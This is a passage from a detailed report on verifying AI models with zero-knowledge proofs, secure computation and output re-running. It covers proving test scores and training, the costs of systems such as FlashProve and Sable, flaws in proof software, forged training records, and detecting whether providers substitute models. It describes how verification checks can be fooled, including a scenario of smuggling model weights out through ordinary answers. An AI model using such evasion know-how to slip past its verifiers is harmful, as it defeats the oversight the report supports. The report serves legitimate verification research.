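In the example, 2 × 5,351 + 100 = 200 × 54 + 2, so the remainder is 2. A prover who claimed the answer was 53 would need a remainder of 202, which is outside the allowed range.

Many layers also replace negative results with zero, so the final output y is the larger of 54 and 0. The equation (y − 54)(y − 0) = 0 means that y must be one of these two values, and checking that neither bracket is negative ensures that it is the larger. For harder functions, such as exponentials, the proof uses a table of values that the prover and verifier both know.

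The verifier sees the inputs, the output and the form of the equations. The prover fills in the weights, the sum and the remainder and keeps them secret. The proof shows that these numbers satisfy every equation. It also covers the calculation of the weights' hash, which shows that they match the commitment.

A large model produces billions of equations, which the verifier can check together with one random test. In simplified form, the proof system packs the equations into polynomials, and the verifier compares the polynomials at a point chosen at random from N possibilities. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false claim passes with probability at most d/N. For a degree of one billion and 2^124 possible points, that probability is less than 2^−94.

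Numbers in a proof system wrap round at a large prime, much as hours wrap round at twelve. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. This is small enough that an equation could hold after wrapping even if the real calculation was wrong, so Sable also has to prove that every value stays small enough not to wrap. Older systems avoided the problem by using much larger primes, but their arithmetic was slower.

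Some proof systems also need a one-time setup, in which someone generates public numbers from secret randomness, then destroys the randomness. Anyone who kept the randomness could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could reuse the numbers from a public setup with more than 75 participants, only one of whom had to be honest. Sable relies on hash functions and does not need this setup.

### What rounding changes

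The proof applies to the whole-number version of the model, which can behave differently from the original. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained image classifiers in whole-number arithmetic and lost 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on three tasks. But when they always rounded down, as earlier work had done, accuracy on a standard image test fell by up to 11.3 points.

Language models are more sensitive, because one different token can change everything that follows. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an openly published model with about 32 billion weights, and found that the original and converted versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. The disagreement is probably less serious than it sounds, because several continuations are often equally good. For two newer Qwen models, the converted versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of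 general knowledge and school mathematics.

A developer who wants to prove its model's answers must therefore serve the whole-number version. If it proves a test score for that version but sells the original, the proof doesn't cover the model it sells, much as the Cambridge enclave audits covered only a compressed version of Llama. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that a company running the original might sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer, because the whole-number version would have chosen a different token.

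More precise arithmetic can also make a proof slower. In the image experiments, proving one training step on one picture took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 2^12 and 328 seconds with 2^15, because each extra bit doubled the size of the lookup tables. The slowdown depends on the proof system. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested GPT-2 with a newer system and found that the length of the text affected proving time much more than the precision of the weights did.

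### The architecture usually stays public

The equations depend on how many layers a model has, how wide they are and how they connect. Most systems therefore hide the weights but not the architecture. That is acceptable for openly published designs, but leading developers treat their architecture as a trade secret.

A proof can reveal a model's design even if the developer doesn't describe it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, expect their proofs to reveal at least the general type of model. They suggest that a developer could disguise some details, such as the number of layers in an image classifier, if it accepted larger proofs.

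*NanoZK* (2026) gives each part of a layer a proof of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes, whatever its width, so the proof's size doesn't reveal the width. Song also tries to hide the number of layers, the number format and the hidden instructions that a company gives its model. In Song's scheme, models in the same class produce proofs of the same size, but the class still reveals roughly how large a model is. Song leaves hiding the type of architecture to future work.

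### Proving a test score

To prove a score, South and colleagues run the model on every question in a test and make a proof for each answer. All the proofs contain the same hash of the weights, so the developer can't use one model for the easy questions and another for the hard ones. Anyone can then check the proofs and add up the score.

They built this with ezkl, a toolkit that converts many kinds of models into equations. The table gives the cost of one output for some of their examples.

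| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit recogniser | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| Face image generator (second half only) | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of weights. The language model has a quarter as many weights as the face generator but performs four times as many operations. Proving a single token for the language model took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file of setup data.

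Proving a model's answers on a whole test takes the proving time for one answer multiplied by the number of questions. For the small image classifier, proving its answers for 10,000 pictures would take about 8.6 hours on one machine. Users don't have to wait for the proofs, because the developer can save the inputs and outputs when the model runs and make the proofs later. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove".

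The work showed that scores could be proved in zero knowledge for many kinds of models, but these models were far too small to raise the safety concerns that call for secret testing.

### Proving what a model learned from

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended the method to training. Their system, ZKAudit, works in two stages. The developer first proves how the model came about:

1. It commits to every item in the training data.
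2. It takes public random numbers and uses them to decide the order in which the model will see the data, so that it can't choose a convenient order.
3. For each batch of data, it proves that the weights changed exactly as the training method requires.
4. It publishes a commitment to the final weights.

An auditor can then ask a question about the data or the model. The developer computes the answer from the committed files and proves that it did so correctly, and the auditor learns only the answer.

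ZKAudit checks whether the developer also used data it didn't declare, which ordinary training records can't show. Extra data would have changed the weights, so the chain of proofs would no longer lead to the final commitment. However, the chain can start from a publicly available model that someone else trained, and the proofs don't cover that model's training data. They also don't reveal whether someone has planted harmful examples in the committed data.

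Making these proofs is slow. At the highest precision, proving one training pass over 15,557 pictures of skin diseases would take about 59 days on one machine, and training usually needs several passes. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore trained the models in full but only estimated the cost of proving the training. The cheapest option that stayed within one percentage point of normal accuracy would cost an estimated $282. Proving the answers to questions put to a finished model costs much less, unless answering them requires more training.

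| Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system rank a film lower than it should? | Film ratings | $0.42 (to within 5 per cent) or $10.59 (within 1 per cent) |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs or settings had been different? | Film ratings | $8,456, including two training runs |
| Does the training data contain anything similar to a copyright holder's pictures? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
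| How are demographic groups represented? | The same flower photographs | $108 |

The last row is the main attempt here to prove something about fairness. It used flower data, which has no demographic groups, so it shows only what the calculation would cost. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also cite earlier work on proving that decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks, were trained fairly. A score proof could also show something about fairness if the test compared a model's error rates for different groups.

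By October 2026, researchers had begun to apply proofs of training to language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. For a 512-token challenge, proving took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, and committing to the weights took roughly two more minutes per billion weights.

This is good progress on the time needed for one challenge, but developers train large models on trillions of tokens. At 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens, proving training on one trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years. Proving an entire training run of a leading model is therefore impractical for now, and a verifier would have to check only small parts of it.

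### How far the cost has fallen

Song reports that ZKML, a 2024 system from Daniel Kang's research group, took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processor cores to prove one run of an 81-million-weight version of GPT-2. ZKML was a general tool for many kinds of models. Later that year, zkLLM, which used methods designed for language models and ran on a GPU, proved a calculation on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds.

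General tools have remained slower than specialised ones. Kang's group followed ZKML with ZKTorch in 2025, which needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, according to *DiFR* (2025). The specialised system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) produced a proof for GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor.

In November 2026, Anthropic published the largest demonstration, *FlashProve*, which its researchers built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It proves that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, an openly published Meta model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with agreements on the pace of AI development and protect customers from substituted models.

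| System | Model | Text covered | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million weights | One run | 128 virtual cores | 3,652 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | 223 s |
| Sable (2026), not zero-knowledge | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s |

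Solberg compares these systems by dividing the proving time by the number of weights and the number of tokens. For zkLLM this gives

803 s / (13 × 10⁹ × 2,048) ≈ 30 × 10⁻¹² s,

or 30 trillionths of a second per weight and token. The figure for FlashProve is 0.56 and the one for Sable is 0.69, so the cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 40 to 50 in two years. Some of that comes from faster GPUs.

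FlashProve's figure counts only the weights the model uses. Maverick sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts, so each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights. FlashProve loads the weights into the GPU one section at a time, so a single GPU can handle the model, but the computer also needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

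Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the developer needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that one commitment is enough for about 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second counts all the text the model processes, most of which may be the user's question. By default, the proof confirms only one output token, the one that follows the text. An optional mode checks every token of a longer answer, but by a looser standard. The text can't exceed 1,024 tokens. The speed depends on proving many requests together, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it drops to about 17 tokens per second for a single request.

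One token is enough to answer a multiple-choice question. At 24 proofs every 223 seconds, one GPU could prove the answers to 1,000 short questions in about 2.6 hours. That is practical for an audit, but would have been infeasible with the tools that South and colleagues used in 2024. However, many safety tests require long answers, and agents that work on a task for hours produce far more text than FlashProve can cover.

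Sable proves complete answers, covering up to 16,384 tokens, including the model's random choices between likely words and the rule that ends the answer. Once an answer is finished, the prover can run the model over the whole text in one pass and check every token together. This undercuts an older estimate, which *DiFR* repeats, that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, because the estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token.

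Sable's proofs reveal some information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights. Sable is therefore meant for openly published models. Adding zero knowledge is future work and will probably make Sable slower.

Both systems still take far more computing time than running the model. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of Maverick, and 94 times as much when the comparison system is at its busiest. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own whole-number version of the model, or about 90 times as long as SGLang, a faster program for running language models. Well-configured enclaves slowed normal use by less than 7 per cent in the tests described earlier.

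A factor of 70 is too much for every answer from a popular chatbot, but it matters less for a test that a developer runs once. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If a zero-knowledge proof cost ten times as much, 1,000 test answers of that length would cost only about $640. The more serious obstacles are that FlashProve handles only short texts, that both systems require a whole-number model, and that neither has been shown on the largest commercial models.

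### Proving only part of the calculation

A verifier can reduce the computation needed for proving by accepting proofs of randomly sampled steps. Song designed FlashProve-Next for companies that want to keep running their usual software. The system records the intermediate results from computing an answer, commits to them, and then proves a random selection of steps. Each proof allows for normal rounding error, so the company doesn't need a whole-number version of the model. In trials on five models, all of the roughly 1.85 million honestly computed steps passed.

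If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, the probability that k samples all miss the errors is (1 − σ)^k. By default, Song sets σ at one half and takes 105 samples from each of three groups of steps, so the chance of missing a violation in one group is 2^−105. The prover derives the samples from a hash of its own commitment, so it can keep changing the commitment to try to get samples that miss the errors. Even after 2^64 attempts, its chance of success would be at most about 2^−41.

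But the guarantee applies only when at least half the calculation is wrong, so a company could alter just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly every step. That seems right for a company trying to save money, but it is less reassuring about a state with a particular secret to hide. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

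Sampling hasn't made the system fast either. In a version that uses outside randomness and only 153 samples, proving an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as producing the answer. Song therefore suggests proving about 1 per cent of a company's answers.

Much faster methods exist if the verifier can see part of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a calculation by a 7-billion-weight model in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one. The prover reveals the calculation along one path through the network, and the verifier checks it in about 12 milliseconds. But this also reveals the weights along that path, so repeated checks would gradually reveal the model.

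### When the test is secret too

A developer can publish a proof of a model's test score without publishing the test. South and colleagues describe two main options. The simpler one is to release the questions, the answers and all the individual proofs. Outsiders can then look for problems that the overall score hides, such as a face recognition system that works worse for some groups. But a competitor could use the answers to train an imitation of the model.

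The other option is to prove the marking as well and release only the final score. The questions can also stay private, with a published hash to show that two models took the same test. But a score on an unknown test means little unless someone the public trusts, such as a regulator, vouches for the hashed questions. Someone also has to check the marking program, which is easy for multiple choice but much harder for tests where the model writes code, because the proof then has to cover running that code.

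The developer can see the questions under either option. An earlier commitment to the weights prevents the developer from training on the questions before this test, but the developer can still use them to prepare the next model.

Secure multi-party computation can protect both secrets without relying on a chip maker. Each side splits its data into random-looking shares, and the two sides calculate with the shares. For example, if numbers wrap round at 1,000, the developer could split the weight 52 by keeping 731 and giving the evaluator 321. These add up to 1,052, which wraps round to 52, but either number alone reveals nothing about the weight. The evaluator splits its questions in the same way, and at the end the two sides combine only their shares of the result.

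Each side can add shared numbers on its own, but multiplying two secrets requires the sides to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the overhead. Protecting against participants who break the rules adds even more overhead. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an image classifier with just eight layers this way could take up to 5 petabytes of traffic, for which a cloud company would charge about $450,000.

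Testing a model takes much less work than training one, but modern language models are vastly larger than that classifier. The two sides would still need to check that the developer's shares match its commitment, because the method hides the weights and the developer could otherwise substitute another model's.

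## How have cryptographic checks failed?

Zero-knowledge proofs depend on mathematical assumptions and software rather than on a chip maker's promises. Most of the known failures come from the software, and nearly all happened in cryptocurrencies, where similar proofs protect money and many people look for flaws. A developer can also offer training records as evidence instead of a proof, but researchers have faked such records.

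### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the original form of many proofs, the verifier asks random questions and the prover answers them. The questions must be unpredictable, because a dishonest prover who knew them in advance could prepare answers that hid a false claim. A live exchange convinces only the verifier who took part, so designers use the Fiat–Shamir method to make proofs that anyone can check later. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next question.

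Security arguments for this method usually assume that the hash behaves like a perfectly random number. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that such idealised assumptions can lead people to trust schemes that are insecure in practice. A real hash function is a published program, and a proof system can prove statements about programs, including the hash function itself.

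In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to get false statements accepted by systems based on GKR, a widely studied protocol that checks a calculation layer by layer. Whatever hash function the designers choose, there is some program for which a false proof passes. An ordinary program can also be altered to allow a false proof while still giving all the same answers.

The security of these proofs therefore depends on how the program is written as well as what it calculates. One defence is to choose a hash function too complex for the program to calculate. Another is to let the verifier control the program. The researchers did not attack a proof about an AI model, but some proof systems for AI use GKR, which suits neural networks because both work in layers. If a model's architecture is public, the verifier can generate the equations itself, so a doctored version poses little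 risk, but this is harder if the architecture is secret.

Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the cases where Fiat-Shamir fails are still highly contrived.

The Ethereum Foundation gave a more urgent warning in December 2026. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation considers a cryptographic system behind privacy services such as Tornado Cash vulnerable to today's computers. The foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money, but said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Tornado Cash uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide which deposit a withdrawal comes from. A developer who used the same system to prove something about a model would need to make new proofs with a different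 system.

### How a missing rule lets a false proof pass

A proof shows only that the prover's secret numbers satisfy the equations the programmer wrote. If the programmer leaves out an equation, the prover can choose a number that the calculation should have determined.

In the earlier rounding example, without the limit on the remainder, a prover could pass the check while claiming that 5,351 divided by 100 rounds to 53 instead of 54. Every later layer of the model would then use the wrong value.

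Programmers made almost this mistake in Polygon zkEVM, a system that proves blockchain transactions. According to Cantina's *The 2026 Guide to Securing ZKPs*, the software compared the remainder with the wrong number. For 101 divided by 10, it accepted 9 with a remainder of 11 as well as the correct answer, 10 with a remainder of 1. Polygon has corrected the rule. Another system, Plonky2, sometimes added a false entry when it filled a lookup table. Proofs about AI models use rounding and lookup tables, so they could contain similar mistakes.

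The proof may also leave out a step. Cantina, a security company, advises that a proof about a model should cover the conversion of text into tokens. It also warns against weakening security settings to save time.

In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 flaws reported since 2018 in software for a common family of short proofs.

| Where the flaw was | Flaws | False claims could pass | True claims could fail | Secrets could leak |
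|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations for the calculation | 99 | 94 | 5 | 0 |
| Software that translates the equations | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Software that makes and checks proofs | 23 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Application that uses the proofs | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 141 | 124 | 14 | 3 |

Of the 99 flaws in the equations, 95 were missing or inadequate rules. The most common cause was mistranslating ordinary program logic into equations, followed by failing to restrict the inputs.

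About 88 per cent of all the flaws could have let a false claim pass, whereas only three threatened the prover's secrets. A verifier therefore has more reason than a prover to worry about the software. But the survey counted only published flaws, mostly from security audits, and nobody had demonstrated an attack for many of them. It shows which mistakes programmers make, but it doesn't measure how often finished systems contain them.

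### Flaws and losses since 2025

The Fiat–Shamir method has caused more trouble in software than in theory. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security company OtterSec, describes the same mistake in six proof systems, including Expander, which is based on GKR. The software left part of the claim or proof out of the hash, so a prover could choose that part after seeing the supposedly unpredictable question. OtterSec could then "prove" false mathematical statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. Each team fixed the mistake with a line or two of code between October 2025 and March 2026.

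OtterSec gives several reasons why separate teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the live exchange and leave programmers to decide what goes into the hash. In a large system, the programmers of each part may assume this is handled in another part. Hashing also takes time, so programmers try to do less of it. Ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake because they use an honest prover.

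Other flaws were in the program that checks proofs. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) reports that the checking software of Dusk, a cryptocurrency worth about $60 million, used four values from the prover without checking them, so a dishonest prover could have created unlimited currency. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) describes a checker that could accept data whose stated dimensions didn't match its contents. In November 2026, the blockchain company Scroll fixed its checker a week after receiving a report of a flaw, and said that nobody had exploited it (EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026)).

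The first two known attacks on live systems came in February 2026. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces both to a skipped final step in the setup, which left a placeholder in place of a random value. Anyone could then forge a proof that they were entitled to withdraw money. An attacker took 2.9 ether, worth about $5,000, from a service called Veil. Friendly hackers withdrew about $1.4 million, the full balance, from a lottery called Foom before a thief could.

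Rekt News' anonymous article *Default Settings* puts the Foom figure at $2.26 million and reports that Veil recovered all its money. A security firm had audited Veil, but the audit didn't cover the faulty part. zkSecurity admits it could have missed the same problem, since its clients often don't share this part of their systems.

The failure most directly relevant to AI verification was a flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides its users' transactions. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that the flaw could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins in Orchard, one of Zcash's private pools. Hornby found it on 29 May 2026, and developers completed an emergency repair within days. But Orchard's privacy makes it impossible to prove cryptographically whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes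 New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* reports that it had gone unnoticed since May 2022.

A false proof of a model's score would be hard to recognise afterwards, because the verifier never sees the weights. However, a developer that has kept the weights and the test can prove the score again once the proof software is repaired, so the verifier should require the developer to keep both. If the developer later refused to repeat the proof, the verifier would have good reason to distrust the old score.

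### Finding mistakes before a cheat does

The most thorough remedy is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the software meets its specification. It is well suited to finding missing rules, the largest group of flaws in the survey. But Chaliasos and colleagues found that auditors had used any tools designed for these proof systems in only 5 of 75 audits. Some of the tools were slow, and others worked with only one programming language.

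Formal verification also protects only the parts of a system it covers. In *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, Singh (2026) found three mistakes outside the formally verified part of a system. One let a prover reuse an old proof for a different claim. Checking the equations would not have caught Veil's mistake either, because it was in the setup.

Testing can be more realistic if it imitates a dishonest prover. *ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) introduced faults into proof systems to see whether the checks would catch them. It found eleven bugs in three of the six systems tested.

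AI models have also become useful for finding such flaws. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical flaw that an AI tool found in a library for the proof system OpenVM and that human experts confirmed. The flaw affected only programs that used the library, and the developers have repaired it. Hornby used an Anthropic model to find the Zcash flaw, which had been present for four years. These discoveries are good evidence that auditing with AI works on real systems, but attackers can use similar models.

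A verifier can also ask for two different proofs, or a proof and an enclave's attestation, and accept a claim only if both support it. Chaliasos and colleagues note that a disagreement can halt such a system, which would be serious for a payment network but probably tolerable for an audit. Two proof systems may share flaws, since OtterSec found the same mistake in six proof systems. Combining a proof with an enclave seems safer, because the two have failed for very different reasons.

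### Training records without a proof

Since proving a large training run is far too slow, researchers have looked for cheaper evidence. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", which despite its name is a spot check of training records:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, along with the data and settings used since the last copy.
2. The verifier chooses some of these intervals and repeats the training from one saved copy to the next.
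3. The verifier accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved weights.

The verifier has to allow some difference because chips can round numbers slightly differently. It also has to see the weights and the data, so keeping the model secret would require an enclave or an audit room.

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a training record would take at least as much computation as training the model. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues disproved this by producing fake records that passed the check and took much less computation. A year later, Fang and colleagues, who included several of the method's inventors, found fakes that took even less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. A thief could use a fake record to claim ownership of a stolen model, and a developer could use one to hide how it trained its own model.

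The basic weakness of checking a series of saved weights is that a plausible series doesn't have to come from real training. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove this kind of check secure without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

Later researchers repaired parts of the method. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added a test that relies on models' tendency to remember recently used training data. It caught all the attacks then known from work on proof of learning, but Reuel and colleagues found it unreliable against small additions of harmful data. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh controlled the rounding so that different types of Nvidia GPU produced exactly the same weights. The verifier then no longer has to allow for a difference between the original and re-run weights, but they tested this only on small models. Detecting code and data designed to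 fool partial re-runs was still an open problem in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues.

Even a complete zero-knowledge proof of training can leave the developer too free to choose the random seed, a number that determines things such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer can try many seeds, keep the model it likes best, and give a valid proof of how it trained that one. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, trained 1,000 simple models that differed only in their seeds. By choosing among them, a developer could reverse up to 13.4 per cent of a reference model's confident predictions. The threshold for "confident" was low, since any probability below 45 per cent or above 55 per cent counted.

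Tan and colleagues propose ignoring the training process and proving that the finished weights are close to the best possible ones for the data. For suitable models,

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ,

where w is the developer's weights and w* the best ones. ∇L(w) measures how steeply the model's error changes at w, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If the slope is 0.01 and λ is 0.25, the weights can be at most 0.04 from the best ones, whichever seed the developer used.

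This method preserved nearly all the confident predictions of the best model in tests on five datasets, and the calculation to be proved was up to 246 times smaller than for the full training. But the tests used only two simple types of model, and the method requires a single best set of weights, which large language models generally don't have. For those models, it is more practical to follow ZKAudit and use public random numbers after the developer has committed to its data. Tan and colleagues object that this requires trusting an outside source. It also requires preventing the developer from making a new commitment whenever it dislikes the random numbers.

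## How can an outsider tell that the model tested is the model in use?

Suppose a developer proves in March that its model scores below 20 per cent on a weapons test, then puts a different model on sale in April. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover the model that customers are using. The developer might also compress the tested model before selling it, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, or train it further. Either change could be made honestly and still alter the behaviour that the auditor measured. A file of weights has no equivalent of the seal that inspectors can put on a warhead's container after checking it.

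There is good evidence that some sellers substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the makers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had used, and tested three closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of questions in a medical benchmark correctly through Google's own interface, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Of 24 model offers, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Zhang and colleagues stress that failing such a test is grounds for suspicion, not proof. An anonymous reseller also has less to lose from being caught substituting a model than a developer under audit does.

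Even an honest developer can unknowingly serve a model that behaves differently from the one tested. *DiFR* describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### What each method needs and catches

Researchers have published several ways to connect the tested model with the one in use. The table assumes that the weights are secret.

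| Method | What the verifier needs | What the prover reveals | Changes it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching commitments | Hashes of the weights at the test and in use | The hashes | Any change to the file, if the prover reports honestly |
| Attestation | An enclave, and trust in its maker and host | The hashes | Any change to the weights or code that the enclave loads |
| Re-running answers, with a tolerance | A sealed place to run the weights on recorded questions | Weights and users' text, but only inside that place | Compression and wrong settings, given enough text |
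| Exact replay | The same, plus full details of the chips and software | The same, plus those details | Any change that alters the numbers under comparison |
| Statistical tests | The public interface and a trusted reference | Ordinary answers | Most swaps for a clearly different model |

Checking that the two models' commitments match takes almost no computation, but the verifier also needs evidence that the model with that hash produced the answers customers receive. An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can provide this, though the proof takes much more computation.

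*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes a less demanding way to link the model tested to the model in use. The provider attaches a commitment about the model's internal activity to every answer, and the verifier audits a random selection of sessions. The paper doesn't claim the soundness of a cryptographic proof, and it doesn't cover providers who retrain an entire substitute model to pass the audit. These limits make the method better suited to commercial disputes than to treaties.

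### Why the same question can get different answers

The verifier could also take a recorded question, run the committed weights on it again and compare the answers. This is not simple, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question.

AI chips round numbers after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

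A real chip keeps more digits, but it performs billions of additions and splits long sums into pieces that it handles in parallel. How it splits them depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other users' requests it is processing at the same time. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may be different. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights answered the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

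Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating a model's output exactly, including the order of addition, differences between devices, and hardware errors. A developer who served the wrong model can therefore blame rounding when outputs don't match.

### Tolerating the differences

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so two honest runs soon diverge. This randomness, rather than rounding, causes much of the variation between two answers. *DiFR* removes it by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed.

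In the sampling method that most current software uses, the program gives each possible token i a total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is a random number and T, the temperature, sets how much the randomness matters. The token with the highest total wins. The seed fixes every gᵢ, so the two sides can disagree only if their scores ℓᵢ differ. The verifier calculates its own totals and measures how far the provider's token falls below the winner.

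Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "river", 7.30 for "lake" and 4.10 for "bank". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01 if the provider's answer contains "lake", but would rarely explain the gap of 3.21 if it contains "bank". In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, because even a compressed model picks the same token as the original most of the time.

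The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 questions. They used two types of Nvidia GPU so that honest runs would also differ from one another. The table gives results for the hardest of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the chance that a batch of text from the altered system looks more suspicious than an honest batch, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

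| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 97.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Model's memory of the text compressed to 8 bits | 83.2% | 97.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

The method catches a cheaper version of the model within a page or so of text, but can miss a small change in settings. When the verifier used the same type of chip and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to catch even the smallest changes.

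The provider does no extra computing. The verifier has to run the model but can process a finished answer in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

A second version of the method compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal activity. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. With matching chips, the snapshots could use less than half a byte per token, though the hardest case required up to 30 bytes. But the snapshots show only that the declared model could have processed the text, so a provider could write an answer some other way and run the declared model over it afterwards. Having to run the declared model anyway would remove the savings for a company that wants to cut costs, but it is less likely to stop a state that wants to hide something.

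The researchers also tried the first version on five providers that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, checking about 500,000 tokens from each. Two gave results consistent with what they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them were using an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, and the verifier would need to know a provider's exact settings before accusing it. The audit always asked for the most likely token, so a dishonest provider could have served the right model only for such requests.

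The audit was possible because Llama's weights are public. When a model's weights are secret, somebody has to run them in an enclave or an audit room.

The tolerance also makes some cheating possible. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary answers. Re-running the answers limits how much the intruder can hide, but can't reduce it to zero as long as the verifier accepts small differences.

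### Removing the differences

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the verifier rarely has to accept any difference at all. Most of the apparent randomness comes from conditions that nobody wrote down. If the verifier knows them, it can reproduce every rounding step. The prover has to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that customers use
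- how the model is divided among several chips
- the versions of all the software
- how many requests the chip was processing together at each step

Only the last item changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

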